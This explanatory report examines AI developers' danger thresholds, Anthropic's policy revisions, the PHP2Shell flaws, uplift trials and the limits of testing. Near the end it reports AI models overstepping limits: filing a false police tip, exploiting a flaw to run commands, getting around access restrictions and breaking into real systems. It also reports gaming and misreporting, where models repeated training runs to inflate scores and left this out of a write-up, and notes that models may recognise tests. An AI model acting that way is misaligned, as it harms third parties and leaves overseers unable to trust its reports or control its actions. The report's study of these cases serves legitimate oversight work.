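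Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) stopped listing the safeguards that future levels would require. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophes significantly more likely. This leaves room for safeguards that nobody has thought of yet, but makes compliance harder to judge. Two competent inspectors who agree that a company has installed a filter may still disagree about whether its argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what makes a good argument.

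### How one threshold changed

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research more than any of its other thresholds. The company worries about this ability because faster AI research could bring all the other dangerous abilities in quick succession.

| Version | When a model or company crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | "AI R&D-4": a model could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. "AI R&D-5": one year brings as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024 |
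| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, plausibly because of automation |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much |

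Before version 2.1, Anthropic had a single threshold for AI research. It measured the higher of the two new ones in "effective compute", which combines growth in training compute with the benefits of better methods. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms had been worth another 2.8-fold, and that improvements made after the main training had been worth another threefold:

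4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two years of such progress in a single year would mean an increase of 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The threefold figure was an informal estimate, and if the true figure were twofold, the threshold would be about 550-fold.

The lower threshold, AI R&D-4, soon became hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than the company liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4 and kept only a form of the higher threshold.

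Readers then pointed out that doubling the pace of research could mean doubling either the work researchers get done or the progress they make. Researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make twice as much progress, since they may still have to wait for the same computers to finish their experiments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that progress had to double. It also added the possibility of AI replacing the company's researchers, and changed the baseline from 2018–2024 to the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.

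Anthropic described the revision as mostly a clarification, but whether progress counts as doubled can depend on the baseline. On Epoch AI's capability index, for example, the leading models' rate of improvement nearly doubled in 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. A rise of 20 points a year would be more than double the earlier rate but well short of double the later one. Whether progress counts as doubled also depends on how the scale Anthropic uses is spaced.

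Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to cross. Suppose human researchers once increased effective compute ninefold a year, but have since run short of ideas and would now manage only threefold without AI. With AI's help, growth stays at ninefold. Because these gains multiply, doubling the pace means squaring the growth factor. Under version 3.1, the pace has doubled from what it would be without AI, since 3 × 3 = 9. Under version 3.4, growth would also have to double from its earlier pace, reaching 9 × 9 = 81, so AI could be responsible for half the progress without the company crossing the threshold.

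Anthropic explains that in such a case there could be a strong argument that progress will continue at the same rate. It wants the threshold to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". For the same reason, the threshold now requires that the current trend seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration, while version 3.1 required only that it "could".

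This reasoning makes sense if the danger is that AI will advance too fast for society to adapt, but it is less convincing if the danger is that a company will depend on AI systems to do its research when it can't fully trust them. That can happen even if AI progresses at a steady pace. AI R&D-4 dealt with this second danger directly by requiring Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from models with harmful goals. Version 3.0 covers part of it with a new threshold for systems that have enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage.

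Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new research threshold first among the changes to the policy. The report covers models as of 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident that its models were below the threshold.

### The commitment to pause

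Anthropic described version 2.1 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. For example, if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, the company would pause training until that security was in place.

A footnote weakened this promise by allowing Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its models would then add little to the overall risk. If it lowered its requirements, it would also acknowledge the danger and urge the US government to act. Williams and Freund note that the 2023 policy had allowed such an exception only in an "extreme emergency". OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

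Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It plans to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, but security against theft by states is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past the research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
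- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then delay as needed until its own safety measures are at least as good.

Both promises depend on Anthropic having good evidence about other companies' unreleased work, and it concedes that it often won't. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite when it published version 3.0. The first was that "pre-set capability levels" had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were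 available by the time such studies finished.

Anthropic used ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking other companies or governments to do the same. The second reason was that governments had acted slowly and were prioritising growth and competition. The third was that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

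All three stemmed from the concern that a pause might not make the world safer if competitors carried on. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while more careful developers could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

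Suppose three companies each create a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a given year. If one of them stops and the other two carry on as before, the total risk falls from about 3% to about 2%. A pause can therefore reduce risk even when competitors continue. It makes the world less safe only if it raises the combined risk from the other two by more than one percentage point, perhaps because they speed up or lose access to the first company's safety research. Anthropic may be right that pausing would make the world less safe, but it has a strong commercial reason to believe so.

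### Learning from experience, or moving the line?

One reading of these revisions is that Anthropic learned from experience. It wrote the 2023 policy when AI models were mostly chat programs, and some of the policy's thresholds turned out to be badly placed. In 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, at the level the policy had described, didn't require ASL-3 safeguards after all. The company also publishes its revisions and usually explains them.

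Some revisions have partly loosened a threshold. Version 3.0 covered new biological and chemical weapons only if they could cause far more damage than Covid-19. Since version 3.3, from May 2026, damage comparable to Covid-19's has been enough. But the newer wording also limits the threshold to models that can replace scarce experts, of whom there might be only hundreds in the world. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing these experts is the main route to such weapons but worries about considering only that route.

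The other reading is that Anthropic changes its thresholds as its models approach them. The best evidence is that it removed the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after saying how hard it was becoming to rule out that a model had crossed it. Under version 2.1, a model counted as having crossed a threshold if Anthropic couldn't show that it hadn't, so growing doubt should have led to stronger safeguards. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and it now publishes regular risk reports, so much of the work that AI R&D-4 would have required continues, but Anthropic doesn't have to show that the risk is acceptable.

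In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's research threshold. Five days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Mowshowitz expects companies to follow the purpose of their thresholds more than the exact wording. They will change or get around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and they will treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically hasn't. This may often lead to sensible decisions, but companies were supposed to commit in advance so that safety wouldn't depend on their judgement when they are in a hurry to release a model. Mowshowitz would let companies relax their rules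 given good evidence, but would require much stronger evidence when a model is about to cross a threshold.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They think the loss of the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, and that few people would react as strongly to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then defends a release. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they point out that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

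On balance, they prefer a policy that states its limits honestly to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They also value the regular risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they worry that Anthropic still largely grades its own work, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

The change made some people lose trust in Anthropic's commitments. Williams and Freund think the company had given the impression, despite the footnote, that its promise to pause was binding, and had failed to correct that impression. The defence based on competition also has a weakness, because each leading company is one of the competitors that the others give as a reason not to slow down.

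Binding rules for every developer would largely remove that excuse. In March, Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic should do more to promote such rules if it believed its own argument. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and described voluntary steps the company had taken towards them.

A company could also make its own thresholds more credible by limiting when it can change them. For example, it could apply a relaxed threshold only to models it hasn't yet begun to train. Under that rule, Anthropic could still learn from its mistakes, but Opus 4.6 would have remained subject to AI R&D-4, and the models in the August report would have been judged by the earlier wording.

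## Danger defined by added risk and circumstances of use

The companies' capability thresholds depend on what a model could do, and mostly leave out how likely anyone is to be harmed. A model that could help people make a weapon crosses such a threshold however many people want to make one. Some researchers think this is a mistake because no ability is dangerous in itself. They would judge a model by how much harm it adds under the conditions in which people use it.

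### Starting from a limit on risk

A risk threshold names a harm and sets a limit on its probability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. (California's legal definition of catastrophic risk sets no such limit.)

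Other industries have limits of this kind. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should be at most one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A developer would start with a limit on risk, map the ways a model's abilities could lead to the harm, and work out how capable the model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit. When they wrote, companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model can't get access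 to it.

Suppose that 100 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. A developer then releases a model that triples the number of attempts, because more people think they could manage it, and doubles each group's chance of success:

300 × 0.002 = 0.6

The model has added 0.5 expected attacks a year. The chance of at least one successful attack in a given year has risen from about 10% to 45%.

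Suppose the government allows a model to add at most 0.2 expected attacks a year, for a total of 0.3. If the number of attempts stays at 100, the chance of success can triple before the model reaches the limit. If attempts triple, the model reaches the limit without improving anyone's chance of success. The right capability threshold therefore depends on how potential attackers respond, which no test of the model can measure.

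### More principled, but harder to estimate

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they deal directly with harm to society, while computation and abilities are only proxies for it. A developer can also measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so avoid spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. A company that has set its limit in advance can't decide after an assessment that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

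The drawback is that someone has to estimate the risk, and every input in the example above is a guess:

| Input | Why it is hard to know |
|---|---|
| 100 attempts a year | People who fail have good reason to keep quiet |
| 0.1% chance of success | Successes are too rare to count. Over a third of decades would have none |
| Attempts triple | This depends on the motives of people nobody has identified |
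| Chance of success doubles | Uplift trials can study this, but their volunteers aren't real attackers |

If all four inputs were too high or all were too low by a factor of two, the true figure could be as low as 0.04 or as high as 9.6, so an estimate of 0.6 would do little to help decide whether the model stays within its limit.

A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. If the developer in the example understated each of the four inputs by 30%, the added risk would fall from 0.5 to about 0.1, well within the limit, and an outsider would find it hard to prove any single input wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it. Regulators could also make their own estimates. Governments have the intelligence about potential attackers, but regulators would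 need companies' help to learn how people use the models.

Even with perfect risk estimates, someone would have to choose the limit, and limits in other industries vary too widely to offer much guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

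The limit also has to match the range of dangers it covers. American regulators used to limit the risk from each of three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same overall. An AI developer that applied the combined figure to each of three dangers separately would allow three times the risk.

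For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers keep relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, and use risk estimates to help set them. A company that exceeds a risk threshold might have to inform its board or a regulator, for example, but wouldn't automatically have to stop a release.

### Added to what?

Cyberattacks and attempts to make weapons existed before AI, so it makes little sense to hold a model responsible for all of them. For such dangers, Koessler and colleagues prefer limits on marginal risk, the increase in risk that a model causes. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks.

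It is less clear what to compare the model with. Suppose a second company releases an equally capable model after the first company's model has raised the expected number of attacks from 0.1 to 0.6. The second model is as dangerous as the first when compared with a world without AI, but it adds almost no danger to the world as it is. Each company can now truthfully argue that withdrawing only its own model would leave the figure at 0.6, although withdrawing both would return it to 0.1.

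Anthropic and OpenAI have used similar reasoning in clauses that let them relax safeguards if a competitor goes first. Koessler and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse if companies also count models they expect competitors to release, because each may then behave recklessly, assuming the others will. A shared baseline would avoid this, but companies have little reason to agree on one that makes their models look more dangerous.

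### "AI safety is not a model property"

Traditional safety engineers judge a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*). Researchers who study the safety of the most advanced AI models typically look at factors that don't depend on a particular use, such as whether a model can explain how to make a bomb.

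The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this second approach can't work for most kinds of misuse. In their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that asking whether a model is safe is usually meaningless without specifying the context.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page or file, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Filters that scan incoming mail and block known harmful sites are a better defence, and they work just as well when a person wrote the message.

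Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about general biology, so a model that refused them all would be useless to biologists. Information about pathogens is also already on the internet. The attacker still has to obtain materials, grow cells without killing them or getting infected, and spread the result. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI could help with these steps too. Models have become much more capable since 2024, so the steps may now offer less protection.

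Instead of asking whether anyone could misuse a model, to which they think the answer is always yes, they would assess its marginal risk. That depends on who has access, what defences exist and which physical steps remain. The attack example can show how much these matter. Suppose that suppliers of materials start checking their customers, which halves every group's chance of success, or that the developer gives access only to vetted researchers, none of whom misuse it:

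| Circumstances | Expected attacks without the model | With the model | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can use the model | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Anyone can use it, but suppliers check customers | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Only vetted researchers can use it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The model and its abilities are the same in every row.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. They also see an advantage in models that stay on their developer's computers, because the developer can review hundreds of requests from one account, which makes it much easier to recognise a criminal than a single request for an email would.

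Judgements about added risk can also become outdated quickly. The essay reports that openly released models added little cybersecurity risk from automatically finding software flaws. Two and a half years later, AI systems helped find two flaws in software behind most of the world's websites.

### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language used, by some estimates, on more than 70% of websites. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since a 2024 security audit. They couldn't agree on a fix, partly because every option risked breaking other software, and nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to run commands on someone else's server.

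That changed in 2026, when outside researchers examined PHP with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. A researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws on 11 August, and OpenAI and two other companies also found them. The reports showed how serious the problem was, and fixing it became the top priority for PHP's security team.

The repair took ten weeks, and the secret got out shortly before the end. Rumours spread online, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack method working. A software distributor then released the repair a few hours early, which let attackers study it before most users could install it. PHP's developers published the official fixes on 21 October, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

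OpenAI said advanced AI found the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The known dates support this, since the first attempted attacks came on 17 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), more than two months after Calif's report. But a suspected China-linked group also used AI in an attack that took full control of 25 servers (The Hacker News, 2026, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*).

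A capability threshold for finding software flaws would have applied equally to the people repairing PHP and the people attacking it. If the models had refused to look for flaws, they would also have stopped the audits. Public code alone usually doesn't show whether the person asking about it wants to repair it or attack it.

The discovery made some websites safer and others less safe, depending mostly on how they were run. Owners who installed the fixes at once removed a serious weakness that might otherwise have remained for years. But the fixes covered only PHP 8.2 and later versions, and Greig cites an estimate that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive one. Those systems became less safe because attackers now knew about an existing weakness.

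The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the same ability can help or harm. It also shows a limit to their preferred remedy, because defences outside the model work only if people adopt them, and many website owners don't. Even with hindsight, it is hard to say how much risk there was. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

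### A small model files a false police tip

The PHP audits required very capable models, but a model can cause some kinds of harm with hardly any ability. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of these was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the page's tip form, claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched the description.

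No company lists filling in a web form as a dangerous ability. The incident resulted from a propensity of the model, a gap in its instructions and its access to the live internet. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The model's tip was marked as spam and never reached the murder investigators, and the police didn't explain why. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

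Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this incident and others from its tests and internal work. In some, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or a token. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's term for most of these behaviours, "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, and that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

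A model's place in a capability ranking doesn't reliably predict whether it will cause harm. Cheap models may cause more incidents in total than stronger ones because people use them more. If a cheap model misbehaves once in a million tasks and does 100 million tasks, it causes 100 incidents. A stronger model that misbehaves ten times as often but does only a million tasks causes ten.

The severity of incidents may still depend on capability. Anthropic considered the October cases significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models in the July disclosure included Mythos 5 and an internal research model, both among the company's most powerful. They gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left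 the test environment connected to the internet. Haiku also had access to real websites, but a false tip is much easier to correct than a break-in. These incidents are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that capability affects how severe an incident can be more than whether one happens.

### What a developer can control

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe accepts that many safety measures belong in the product or its surroundings, but argues that others belong in the model. O'Keefe thinks blanket statements that exclude either kind are unhelpful.

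One reason to keep some safety measures in the model is that its developer can change it directly. OpenAI can change how its models respond to a request to attack a website, but it can't make the website's owner install a PHP update. If developers left safety entirely to others, those others would also have to pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem and think developers have a moral responsibility to bear part of the cost of harmful uses, but they see no legal way to make developers do so.

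Circumstances can also change after a release. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November, a month after the PHP fixes, a new flaw reopened the same route of attack. Anyone who had counted updated servers as safe from such attacks had to revise that judgment. In the attack example, if suppliers stopped checking their customers, the expected number of attacks would rise from 0.3 a year back to 0.6.

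A developer that runs the model on its own computers could respond by restricting access to vetted researchers, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies or monitor their use. Before release, the developer of an open-weight model therefore has to consider the worst circumstances that could plausibly arise while the model remains useful to an attacker, which brings judging the model's danger closer to judging its ability.

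For other models, access is the circumstance AI developers control most directly. They could release a new model first to the people who maintain widely used software, and to everyone else once those people have had time to fix the flaws it finds. PHP's developers needed ten weeks to produce their fix, and even a delay that long would not protect websites whose owners never install the fix.

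## Whether tests can show that a danger threshold has been crossed

A developer can restrict access to a dangerous model only if it finds out in time that the model is dangerous. For most definitions of danger, this means testing the model. It is hard to show that a model falls short of a threshold, especially once it has passed all the easy tests.

### From the wording to a decision

To apply a threshold, a company has to turn its wording into a test, choose a pass mark and decide what to do about the result. For example, a threshold might cover models that "significantly" help people who have basic training to make a biological weapon. Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make one, so they use a proxy, such as written questions or a harmless laboratory task. The pass mark might be that volunteers succeed twice as often with the model as without it. The company then decides whether to release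 the model and with which safeguards.

If a threshold uses a vague word like "significantly", evaluators who understand it differently will design different tests. A test used as a proxy for a harm may also leave out something that the harm requires. For example, a written exam can't show whether someone has the manual skill to carry out an experiment.

A proxy can also be too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It didn't find one, and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

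A danger threshold is of little use if it falls within the test result's margin of error. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research refers to a doubling of the pace of progress. In a public document in August 2026, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the document, the company put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If that estimate could be off by 10% in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.2, so the estimate doesn't show whether the pace has doubled.

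Even a correct decision fails if the safeguards don't work as intended. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk as a result, though not above "low".

Published verdicts can hide most of these uncertainties. According to FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's thresholds for automating AI research as "not reached". A reader can't tell from those words whether the model came close to the thresholds or fell far short.

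### Two kinds of mistake

A developer can mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one, or a harmless model for a dangerous one. Lowering the score at which it restricts a model makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous and that a test gives these results:

| Score that triggers restrictions | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models restricted |
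|---|---|---|
| High | 3 of 10 | 5 of 90 |
| Low | 1 of 10 | 27 of 90 |

If missing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the low pass mark is better, with a total harm of 77 instead of 155. If it is only five times as bad, the high pass mark is better, with a total harm of 20 instead of 32. The right pass mark depends on how bad each mistake is, which the test can't measure.

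With the low score, three-quarters of the restricted models are harmless. A developer that rightly prefers caution will therefore often seem to have overreacted.

### Anthropic's decision to use ASL-3 safeguards

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for a model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. This standard, often called "cannot rule it out", puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is safe.

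Anthropic began preparing its ASL-3 safeguards before any of its models needed them. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't require the safeguards, but that the company expected models in the near future to be increasingly likely to need them. Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025. It had not determined whether the model needed them, though it had ruled out the need for anything stronger.

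This was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, because the safeguards had fairly minor drawbacks and Anthropic could reverse the decision. The new filters targeted extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not single facts that anyone can look up. They required some extra computation and occasionally blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic couldn't take back an answer that had already helped someone make a weapon, but it could remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

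The decision doesn't show that Opus 4 was dangerous, because a "cannot rule it out" standard requires the same safeguards for a model that evaluators don't yet understand as for one that has crossed the threshold. ASL-3 safeguards are therefore only weak evidence about what a model can do.

The standard is also harder to follow when the required response is expensive. A company can add a filter and keep selling its model, but it loses much more by pausing development. Anthropic's removal of its AI R&D-4 threshold in February 2026, the same month it had difficulty showing that Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, fits this pattern.

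Anthropic has since given a stronger reason for its biological safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to a critic by citing "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and attempts at misuse that the company had blocked (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

### Uplift trials in biology

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI system with people who have only their usual tools. Most biological thresholds refer to how much a model helps people, so an uplift trial tests them more directly than an exam given to the model.

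*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that modelled skills with both peaceful and harmful uses. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

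In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied work on a computer instead. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between using AI and not using it. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer tasks either with AI or without it. Both groups were new to complex biological experiments.

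| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Laboratory | Computer |
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Comparison | AI and internet, or internet only | AI and internet, or internet only |
| Main result | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Success with AI, relative to without | 0.79 times | 4.16 times |
| 95% interval | 0.24 to 2.62 times | 2.63 to 6.87 times |

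The laboratory result doesn't rule out an effect from AI. Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so the interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

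Participants' progress on unfinished tasks suggests that AI helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. They also chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

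An increase by a factor of 1.42 would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 9.4%. Even if that figure were exact, it wouldn't be enough to tell whether the models had crossed a threshold, because the companies' published wording is too vague.

The computer-based study found a much larger effect, probably in part because AI is better at answering questions about biology than at helping beginners with hands-on work. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often made mistakes on the more technical parts, and a novice may not recognise them.

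Zhang and colleagues also found that novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the tests didn't measure laboratory skills. The result shows that AI can give novices access to a lot of specialist knowledge, which is only part of what they would need to do harm.

### Getting less from a model than it can give

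In the computer-based study, the AI models often did better alone than the novices using them. Evaluators call this under-elicitation, meaning that a test has not brought out the best the model can do. The laboratory trial may help explain why it happens, since about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although every participant had received four hours of training in using AI.

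Under-elicitation matters more when the aim is to rule out a danger. A trial with ordinary users can estimate what such users will achieve, but a determined attacker might learn to write better prompts or combine the model with other software. This is one reason Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Practice alone may not be enough, though, since participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at the one task where the researchers could test this.

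Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limitation of its August risk report, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### What novices can't show about experts or later models

A trial with novices can't show whether experts would gain more or less from AI than novices do. Experts might gain less because they already know much of what it can tell them, or more because they ask better questions and notice mistakes.

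Expressing uplift as a relative increase can also hide the danger posed by experts who use AI. Suppose AI raises novices' chance of success from 5% to 10%, and experts' chance from 60% to 70%. The novices' success rate doubles, while the experts' rises by only a sixth. But in 100 attempts by each group, AI adds five successes by novices and ten by experts. A danger threshold set at a doubling of the success rate would therefore miss the larger increase in harm, even though it would detect the smaller one.

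Some companies have separate thresholds for new kinds of weapon, which mostly concern AI helping experts. Neither trial tested this, which is a serious gap. The laboratory trial also supplied the equipment and materials, so it can't show whether a novice could set up a laboratory and do a whole project alone.

A positive result also applies to later models more reliably than a negative one. If a model from 2025 clearly helped novices, a stronger model with the same filters would probably help them at least as much, whereas a stronger model might help even if a trial of an earlier one found no clear benefit. Both trials used models from 2025, so their upper limits on uplift are weak evidence of how much the models of late 2026 could help.

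Repeating the laboratory trial for each new model would be slow. The sessions took eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues published the results about six months later. A developer could look for large effects with a shorter trial, but the full trial produced so few successes that a shorter one would probably need easier tasks or many more people.

### Testing whether AI can replace researchers

To test how well a model can do AI research, researchers can give it computers and a research problem and see what it discovers. This requires no volunteers or dangerous materials.

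In October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way to train AI models (Owen, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The benchmark was a method human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement. In a summary with the same title, Owen and Bye (2026) explain that Sol's result would be 35% without an adjustment for the extra time its method took. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying techniques it had already learned.

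Both models exaggerated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced better scores, although they had noted that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeated runs at all. Epoch AI's staff had to check everything, which reduces the time such a system would save a laboratory.

These results bear differently on different parts of the companies' thresholds:

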